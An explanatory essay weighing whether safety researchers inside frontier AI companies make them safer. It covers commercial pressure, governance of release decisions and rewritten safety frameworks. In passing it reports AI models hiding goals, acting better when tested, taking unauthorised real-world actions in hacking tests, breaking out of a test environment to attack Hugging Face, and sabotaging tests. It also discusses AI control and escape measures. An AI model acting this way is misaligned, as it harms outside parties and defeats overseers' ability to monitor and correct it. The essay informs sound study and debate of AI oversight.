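# Do safety researchers inside profit-seeking AI companies make those companies safer?

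## The question and the people it concerns

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier AI companies. Each employs safety staff, whose main job is to use research, testing, protections against misuse or internal policy to reduce the harm the company's AI could do. Many of them took the job because they think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Their employers sell the models, compete for customers and investors, and spend the proceeds on training stronger models. People who worry about AI have long argued about whether safety staff make these companies safer, and in the autumn of 2026 the argument reached a much wider public.

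Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the race to build ever stronger AI. Two of his colleagues publicly agreed with much of it but stayed in their jobs, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 25 percent,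 according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

More than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter in July warning that AI development could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observed that most people who issue such warnings then go back to work and build more powerful AI. Marks said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear could be a sound reason to stay, or it could be what people need to believe in order to keep work they love. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits that he reasoned that way for years.

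The question here concerns safety staff, the people whom a company employs to reduce harm. Fear of AI does not by itself put someone in this group. Coxon researched how to train models, which is capabilities work, meaning work that aims to make models able to do more. Amodei runs Anthropic. Both may affect how careful the company is, but neither is safety staff in this sense.

### What safety staff do before a release

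In the weeks before a company releases a model to customers or the public, its safety staff do roughly four kinds of work. Companies divide this work differently, and in a small team one person may do two of the four kinds.

Alignment researchers test how a model behaves when it has room to misbehave. They put it in invented situations, such as a coding task where cheating is easier than solving the problem, and read the transcripts for lying, sabotage and attempts to get round restrictions. They also look for signs that the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. Some examine the computations inside the network for goals that don't appear in its text. If researchers find a bad habit early, the model can be trained further, but a problem found in the last week before release is more likely to end as a published warning. Marks modestly calls these techniques "methods that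 can nudge AIs towards better behavior." Nolan reported that Anthropic has told investors its models are now better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their goals, and that it may find alignment harder to measure as a result.

Another group tests models for dangerous abilities. The company's safety framework, a published policy, lists the abilities to test for and what the company must do when a model has them. The listed abilities typically include helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer networks and automating AI research. The testers try to get the best possible performance out of the model, often using a version that does not refuse requests, because a test that underrates the model makes it seem safer than it is. They then judge whether the model has reached a threshold in the framework. Testing has its own risks. During tests of hacking ability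 in 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world.

Safeguards staff assume that the model can do harm and try to stop users from using it that way. They train it to refuse certain requests, build classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers) and recruit people to attack these defences before criminals do. They also have to decide how strict the filters should be, which is as much a commercial decision as a safety one because every filter turns away some legitimate customers.

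Policy and reporting staff write the safety framework and deal with outside evaluators, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, which test models or review a company's safety claims. They also assemble the system card, the report on testing and safeguards that a company publishes with a model. Executives base their decisions partly on what these staff show them, and the public seldom learns what the system card leaves out.

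AI models now do some of this work. Anthropic says in its prospectus for potential shareholders that its models write a large and growing part of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model inside the company could therefore damage the work meant to detect it.

### What "profit-seeking" means in practice

A frontier AI company can care about the public good and still be under commercial pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance several interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists these as the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover pages give no formula for balancing them, though there are plenty of figures on the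 stockholders' side.

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But its quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Price cuts and discounts, possibly a response to competitors' price cuts, cost it roughly $600 million. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented computers at short notice. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company needs its sales to keep growing.

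Investors expect much more growth. In June 2026, the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its valuation of $965 billion. That is five to seven times the third-quarter rate. In November the company sold shares at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing, probably in 2027, according to CNBC reporting in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the pressure for profits after a listing as a test of the company's founding commitment. Anthropic pays employees partly in stock, so those who argue for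 a delay may bear a small share of its cost.

Anthropic also has to contend with its rivals' releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's weak quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's model Astra. By September OpenAI was telling reporters that it had begun training something significantly more powerful. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's prospectus as an admission that the company will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

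For a tester who wants three more weeks, all of this means a deadline. Executives at both companies dispute that safety and capability inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They have a point, since business customers do not want a coding assistant that deletes files or lies about its work, and safety research that prevents this helps sell the product. But the same models can do more damage when they stray, and commercial interest gives much weaker support to tests that take time, refusals that annoy customers, and limits on how the company uses its own models.

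### Three meanings of "safer"

People who disagree about safety staff are often measuring different things.

Product safety is the narrowest sense of "safer." A product becomes safer if it causes less harm after release, for example by helping fewer people create malware or phishing scams and harming fewer users through bad advice. Outsiders can check much of this by using the product.

Company conduct is broader. It covers how carefully the company trains, tests and guards its models, including its internal use of them for research or coding, whether or not it ever releases them to the public. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, no customer had asked them to, so even a perfect filter on the public product would not have stopped them. As models take over more of the research, more of the danger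 comes from internal use, which outsiders can see least.

Total risk is the combined chance of catastrophe from all AI developers. It depends on what one company does and how the others respond. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. If he is right, a change at one company affects total risk largely by changing that competition.

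An action can make a product safer and still increase total risk. Suppose a company has a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and its executives refuse to sell it in that state. The safeguards team builds a good filter, so the model goes on sale in March instead of June. A rival responds by releasing its own model in April instead of July and dropping half its tests, while the first company spends the spring's revenue on training a stronger successor. The filter made the product safer, but total risk may well have gone up. If the executives would have sold the model in March anyway, with no filter, then the filter made the product less dangerous without speeding anything up. Whether the team's work reduces total risk therefore depends on what the company would have done without it.

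### The whole team and one more person

The effect of having a safety team, compared with having no safety staff, can differ from the effect of adding one more person to it. Someone deciding whether to take or leave a safety job needs to estimate the second effect.

If R(n) is the risk that remains when a company has n safety staff, the whole team reduces risk by R(0) − R(n), and one more person would reduce it by R(n) − R(n+1). In an invented example, the risk might be 10 units with no safety staff, 6 with twenty, and 5.95 with twenty-one. The team of twenty has removed 4 units, an average of 0.2 each, but the next recruit removes only 0.05 because the first twenty have already run the most useful tests. The next recruit can also contribute more than the average, for example when a test needs five people and the team has four.

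Even R(n) − R(n+1) overstates a researcher's effect when somebody else would have taken the post, because the number of staff stays the same and only the person differs. Benton says many safety researchers he knows believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. The first belief must be truer of some jobs than others. A vacancy in alignment research probably attracts other people who worry about alignment, so the company may lose more in skill and standing than in conscientiousness. The effect of leaving also depends on what the person does next. Benton went to METR, so his work on AI risk continues outside the company.

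The two answers can even be opposites. A safety team might do harm on balance because its existence reassures regulators and investors, who then let the company move faster. A twenty-first member would add almost nothing to that reassurance but might still catch a fault that the other twenty missed. Adding that person would then do good, even though the world would be better off without the team. Similarly, each of twenty researchers may be right that their own departure would barely affect the company, while all twenty are wrong about what would happen if they left together. Bengio addressed his appeal to the whole profession, so an argument that one employee is replaceable does not answer it.

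### What evidence exists

The closest thing to direct evidence is a company's decision to delay a model, limit who can use it, or cancel it. Such decisions are informative when the record shows who objected and what the company gave up. Often the record lacks these details, and companies have good reason to describe technical or commercial delays as caution.

Company documents are another source. A prospectus carries more weight than a blog post because false statements in it expose the company to legal liability, which is mostly not true of a blog post. Rijo reported that on 2 November 2026, one week after its first filing, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. This admission is dated and checkable, and it concerns something outsiders could not have observed. But a prospectus is also meant to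 sell shares, and Mowshowitz thinks that in this one Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Testimony comes from the people who know most, with Hubinger and Marks speaking from inside the companies and Benton from just outside. Those who stay have a motive to think their work matters, and those who leave have a motive to think staying was hopeless. Neither group has seen how the same company would behave without its safety staff. Comparing AI companies with each other, or with industries such as aviation, partly makes up for this, but the things compared always differ in more than their safety staff.

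A controlled experiment would settle more. It would randomly assign safety teams to half of a large group of similar companies and count the accidents. But only a handful of frontier AI companies exist. Researchers also choose their employers, and those who worry most probably prefer a company that is already careful, so finding many safety staff at a careful company does not show whether the care or the staff came first. The companies copy one another's techniques and react to one another's releases, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. And the outcome that worries Hubinger most has not happened at any company.

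## Setting the comparison: the company with and without its safety staff

Without an experiment, anyone who asks what safety staff achieve has to imagine a second company, identical to the real one except that nobody has the job of reducing harm. People who argue for safety staff usually compare how the two companies would handle a model with a serious flaw in the weeks before its release. In this comparison, staff at the real company find the flaw and leaders act on it, while the imaginary company sells the model with the flaw.

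### A flaw, a finding and a decision

Any of these steps can fail, so the team's effect depends on three shares. Let f be the share of planned releases with a serious flaw. Let d be the share of those flaws that safety staff find in time and nobody else would have found. Let a be the share of those findings on which leaders act, by fixing the model, holding it back, limiting who can use it or cancelling it. A warning in the system card does not count as acting if the model goes out unchanged. The share of planned releases that the team spares a serious flaw is then f × d × a.

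Suppose f is 10 percent, d is 50 percent and a is 30 percent. These figures are invented, since no company publishes real ones. Out of 100 planned releases, 10 have a serious flaw, staff find 5 of the flaws, and leaders act on 1.5 of them. The team has prevented 1.5 bad releases, and the other 8.5 still go out, 3.5 of them with the company's knowledge.

The same calculation works for one new hire. If the team would find 50 percent of flaws with this candidate and 40 percent with the person likely to be hired instead, the candidate prevents 10% × 10% × 30% = 0.3%, or about one bad release for every 333 releases. Preventing even that one matters if the flaw could help someone start an epidemic.

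Both figures are zero if a is zero, however good the testers are, and both double if a rises from 30 to 60 percent, even if the company hires no more researchers. So an outsider can learn more from what leaders did when staff brought them bad news than from the size of the safety team or the quality of its papers.

A single figure for a also combines flaws that are easy to fix with flaws that are not. Some take a day of retraining, while others force the company to give up a launch. If nine in ten flaws are easy to fix, an average of 30 percent could mean that leaders act on a third of those and none of the rest. Such a team would look effective in most weeks but fail whenever safety cost real money. Staff do have some influence over a. A transcript of a model sabotaging its own test will persuade an executive more than a general worry will, and a team that has raised ten false alarms will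 struggle to get executives to take its next warning seriously.

Alignment research can reduce f. If better training methods cut f from 10 percent to 8 percent while d and a stay the same, the number of flawed releases falls from 8.5 per 100 to 6.8. That is a slightly larger gain than the whole team achieved by finding flaws, and it doesn't require an executive who is willing to act on a flaw in the last week before a launch. The company does have to adopt the methods, which it will do more readily if they also improve the product.

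The arithmetic treats all flaws as equally bad. It counts only releases, so it leaves out damage from internal use. It also leaves out any risk that safety work adds by helping the company grow faster.

### Other things an insider might do

Safety staff can study models before release, as well as models that the company keeps for its own use. Outsiders often have to wait until customers get access, and may never see the internal models. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), lists stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments and stronger collaborators among the advantages of working inside. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises every such engineer against joining, concedes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have produced landmark alignment research. But it objects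 that the companies put far more effort into making AI powerful, and that a researcher who discovers something important may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

Published research avoids that last problem, because a method that rivals adopt lowers f at companies where its inventor never worked. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, bases much of his case on this in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks a company can often get large safety benefits for a very small "safety tax", meaning the money, speed or performance it gives up to take a precaution, and that competitors will copy precautions if the tax is small enough. He has a large financial interest in Anthropic, because his wife is a co-founder and its president.

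Policies can also spread between companies. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar documents within about a year. The timing is consistent with that, but the two companies might have written the documents anyway, and their leaders may not act on them.

Safety staff can also influence their colleagues. An engineer who has lunch with an alignment researcher may start to take a strange test result seriously, and executives may find it harder to overrule a large group of such engineers. 80,000 Hours says an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", but that this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. But a new safety researcher surrounded by talented, friendly people who think the risk is manageable may come to agree with them, and will find it hard to tell whether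 that is because of their arguments or because of spending time with them.

Finally, insiders could warn the public or act in a crisis. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence carried weight because he is responsible for the work, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. A junior employee has much less to offer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* predicts that companies will reserve their most sensitive information for senior people and will cut off anyone who blows the whistle. An employee therefore gets one chance to speak out and has to guess when to use it. There may never be an obvious moment, because evidence that alarms a researcher can look like a technical quibble to a legislator.

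### Joe Carlsmith's case, and his doubts

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues for joining a frontier AI company but concedes more than most people who have made that case. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it writing about how AI might escape human control. He was leaving to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should think and behave.

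He concedes that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from models that disobey such a document, and that better wording won't restrain a model that ignores it. But he thinks a model could also cause catastrophic harm by doing exactly what its instructions say. He also expects the document's content to interact in important ways with the effort to make models obey it, and he considers himself unusually well suited to the work.

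He argues more broadly that frontier companies can do some useful things better than anyone else. They can study frightening behaviour in the newest models and publish their findings, set good habits for the industry, support sensible regulation, and eventually put large numbers of AI systems to work on alignment research. He thinks these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

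That thought experiment removes the whole company, not just its safety staff, and Carlsmith warns that it has to account for what everyone at Anthropic would be doing instead. If its researchers had spread out among governments, non-profits and rival companies, the world without Anthropic might be better than it first seems. He doesn't think the answer settles his own decision. He says that a new employee by default strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm, but a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm.

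But Carlsmith worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, and admits that he is adding to the problem. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, but expects social pressure to affect what he says. He knows that his views may drift, and that his arrival may lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should. A commenter asked why someone who might have to call a model unsafe would accept shares that could lose value if he did. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he also cared about having money to donate, his family's security and his own freedom. He said he would take the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

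Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future. He sees a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it, and he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He believes nobody has an adequate plan, and the best one he knows of relies on luck or on getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time.

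A dangerous company may be where a careful person can do the most good, so one reader was too quick to comment that all this amounted to a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. But the argument for working inside is weakest when it relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a heavy commercial cost, and Carlsmith says he is wary of any case that does. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He wrote the essay before his first day, so it records his hopes and fears but can't show what he achieved there.

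### A few people at a careless company

Anthropic is a fairly easy case, because many of its staff share Carlsmith's worries. Buck Shlegeris considers a much harder one in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He works at Redwood Research, which looks for ways to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. The company he imagines is in a great hurry, its leaders pay lip service to the risks, and only ten people there seriously worry about misalignment.

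These ten have little political capital. They keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3 percent of the company's computing power. Their safety measures must use few resources and barely inconvenience their colleagues, who will remove anything that slows them down. Within those limits, the ten could collect evidence of danger, make it harder for an AI to escape, and do alignment research. Researchers elsewhere could help by designing techniques that a small team can run by itself. Shlegeris concludes that having ten such people is much better than having none.

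This changes the last step in the chain, because the ten need leaders only to leave a monitoring program switched on, not to delay a launch. A company could have a value of *a* close to zero for expensive decisions and still tolerate a lot of cheap protection.

Commenters thought he was too generous. One, drawing partly on experience at Google, argued that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work, since even getting the necessary information means bothering busy people. This commenter guessed that the ten would get about 0.3 percent of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but thought they could do useful work with it and could probably monitor the company's internal use of AI by reading the records afterwards. The commenter also thought that a carefully chosen group might achieve something, but that ten randomly selected safety researchers probably wouldn't achieve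 much. Someone replied that at least some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

Shlegeris says that his argument does not apply to Anthropic, where one more person adds much less to the company's ability to put safety techniques into practice. Whether scarcity makes a researcher more valuable at the careless company depends on how much less its leaders listen. Suppose that 20 percent of its planned releases have a serious flaw, that the ten find 30 percent of the flaws, and that leaders act on 10 percent of what they find. Together they prevent 0.6 bad releases per 100, or 0.06 each. At a careful company, where 10 percent of planned releases have a serious flaw and leaders act on 60 percent of the flaws found, a new recruit who raises the share found by one percentage point also prevents 0.06. In this invented case, the careless leaders' inaction cancels out the whole advantage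 of being one of the few. Each of the ten does more good than the recruit only if they can protect the company without asking its leaders, and Shlegeris and his critics disagree about whether they can.

### "Someone less careful would take the job"

Many people defend working inside AI companies by saying that if they refused, someone less careful would take the job. This replacement argument starts from a sound idea, which 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) illustrates with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, other surgeons would probably have done many of them, so her choice saved fewer than 100 lives.

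To be a reason to take a job, the argument also requires that the company would fill the post anyway and that the other person's lack of care would affect the work. That is plausible for someone who decides how strict a filter should be, or whether an ambiguous test result crosses a threshold, if there are plenty of competent applicants and many of them think the danger is exaggerated. It is less plausible for someone who keeps a computing cluster running, because worried and unworried engineers would do that in much the same way.

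Safety posts may also stay empty. 80,000 Hours describes some of them as very hard to fill because they demand a lot of skill, often years of experience, and a good understanding of both the technology and its risks. If a post would otherwise stay empty, the replacement argument understates the effect of accepting it. If an empty post would leave d at 30 percent, a hire who raises it to 50 percent prevents 0.6 bad releases per 100, rather than 0.3. A candidate who thinks the post has an even chance of staying empty should expect to prevent 0.45.

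Kuhn argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that someone who joins a firm that hires every qualified person it can find, such as the trading firm Jane Street, displaces nobody. Frontier AI companies may be similar. 80,000 Hours takes their high salaries and fast hiring as signs that a shortage of talent holds them back. If so, a safety researcher who joins adds to the company's safety staff instead of replacing another hire. But a worried capabilities researcher also makes the company bigger, and can't justify the job by saying that someone more reckless would otherwise have it.

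The runner-up for a job would probably also have done the work less well, because companies try to hire the best candidate. This is a reason to accept a job that reduces risk and to refuse one that increases it. A capabilities researcher might claim to do no harm because the next person would have been just as productive. That would be true only if the researcher were mediocre, and *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns against letting humanity's future depend on that.

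The comparison also depends on what the runner-up for a job does instead. A person who narrowly misses an alignment job at Anthropic might join METR and do equally valuable work, or might leave the field. The person who gets the job might have left a gap at METR. 80,000 Hours suggests that applicants ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. That is a sensible start, but nobody can trace these moves very far.

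The replacement argument can't justify everything, even when the facts support it. If a replacement would have done half as much harm as you, you are still responsible for the other half, which can still be large. Many moral theories also forbid harming people even if they would suffer the same harm anyway. 80,000 Hours gives the example that shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot them. In its early days, the organisation used an oversimplified version of the argument, partly to defend taking potentially harmful jobs, and it apologised.

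Karnofsky extends the argument from one employee to everyone who shares his fears. If all of them stayed away from AI companies, he told 80,000 Hours, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the overall result would be worse. If he is right, Bengio's appeal to the whole profession fails for the same reason as an appeal to one researcher. But his estimate is a judgement, and he gave no figures for how many key researchers are worried or how long a company would need to replace them.

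A lot depends on whether the remaining competitors would race whatever anyone else did. Carlsmith believes that some would, which is why he doesn't want Anthropic to shut down on its own. He also thinks that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it now, and that people can abuse this reasoning when they mostly want to take part. He and Karnofsky were both speaking in 2025. Since then, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist have both signed the July 2026 letter about losing control of AI. Signing a letter is easy, and other competitors may be as determined as Karnofsky says. But if the leading companies are racing mainly because they fear each other, a mass refusal by their staff could give both companies a reason to negotiate, as well as depriving them of some talent.

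## Checking who can stop a release

A safety researcher who finds a serious flaw the week before a launch still has to persuade someone who can stop the release. The share of such findings that leaders act on (*a* above) depends partly on who makes the final decision and whether any rule binds that person.

### From the last test to the decision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published part of their procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) added a second framework for legal compliance in May 2026 but still called the first the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

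| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, with some outside testers | Staff, with some outside testers | Staff, with some outside testers |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the risk assessment | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
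| Who can overrule | The board and its safety committee | The board | Senior Google management |
| Does a safety employee hold a veto? | No | Perhaps the Responsible Scaling Officer | None published |

OpenAI's staff test a new model in three main areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder. If the model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, the company needs safeguards even during development. Staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads both and, according to OpenAI, advises top management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The chief executive can reject that advice and accept the remaining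 risk.

The board can then step in. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. Delaware's attorney general, who could have opposed the change, published terms under which the committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can stop a launch, but its members are part-time directors who learn about a flaw only if somebody at the company tells them.

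Anthropic assesses its models in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The board normally hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers already create.

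The officer comes closest to a safety employee with a veto, because his duties include approving releases. But the policy has no rule for what happens if he and the chief executive disagree. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies him as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom Anthropic had made chief architect in October 2025, working on the training of its large models. An executive would find a founder harder to ignore than a junior tester. But because McCandlish builds the models, he is not safety staff in the sense used here, and he has more to lose from a delay.

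Google DeepMind has published less about who decides whether to release a model. When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Google releases the model only after a governance body accepts that argument. In 2025 the company's chief operating officer and its senior director of responsibility co-chaired one such body, the Responsibility and Safety Council. The director could object there, but Google has published no rule that lets her block a launch alone.

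An ordinary safety researcher can't stop a release at any of these companies. But researchers control much of what the decision-makers read, and a damning report makes a bad decision harder to defend later. Anthropic must give at least 200 employees the final Risk Report without redactions, so if a chief executive overruled the experts, many employees would know.

### Rules that the company can rewrite

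A company can also rewrite its framework when the rules become burdensome. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

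Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical risk", though it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". That comparison overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what the model can do before OpenAI adds them. Experts were split on the update, and several praised OpenAI for publishing one at all. But OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, so an employee who asks for a costly filter may now have to argue about a rival's model as well as their own.

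Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures fell behind. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the revision the policy's most significant so far. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

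The company now promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern highly capable models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
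- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the executives who feel that pressure.

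Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also added requirements in the same rewrite, including the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every company's safety promises worthless.

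The old promise was less absolute than it sounded, because a footnote in the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. But a tester who showed that a model's safeguards were no longer adequate for its capabilities could still say that the company had promised to stop. Today the same tester has to persuade two executives that the risks outweigh the benefits, and they may answer that a competitor would go ahead anyway.

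The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside control. In April, for example, the trust gained the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But in July Anthropic narrowed its definition of dangerous acceleration in AI research. It no longer counts the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other things slow down enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. Its argument that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway one is reasonable, but it comes from the company that the threshold binds.

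An earlier change looks worse, even if Anthropic's reason for it was right, because the company made it just before it had to meet the standard. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its stronger security standard, ASL-3, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under that standard. Anthropic explained that theft by a few employees hardly affected the main danger, which was large numbers of people misusing the model.

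The law limits this freedom a little. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any material change. But Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI published a similar document in May, so their best-known promises are still largely voluntary.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board put its formal authority to the hardest test so far on Friday 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit controlled the company, and the directors' duty was to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work there. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid"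 with it but gave no example.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but few allies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Jan Leike publicly called on the board to resign. He and Sutskever led the alignment team, which OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power.

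The employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Late on Tuesday 21 November, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board.

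People still disagree about why the directors acted. Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied to the board. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Altman repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. According to a 2025 article by Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review by the company's safety board. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

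OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, also said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

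These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors may have concluded that they couldn't oversee safety unless they could rely on what the chief executive told them, even if no particular product worried them.

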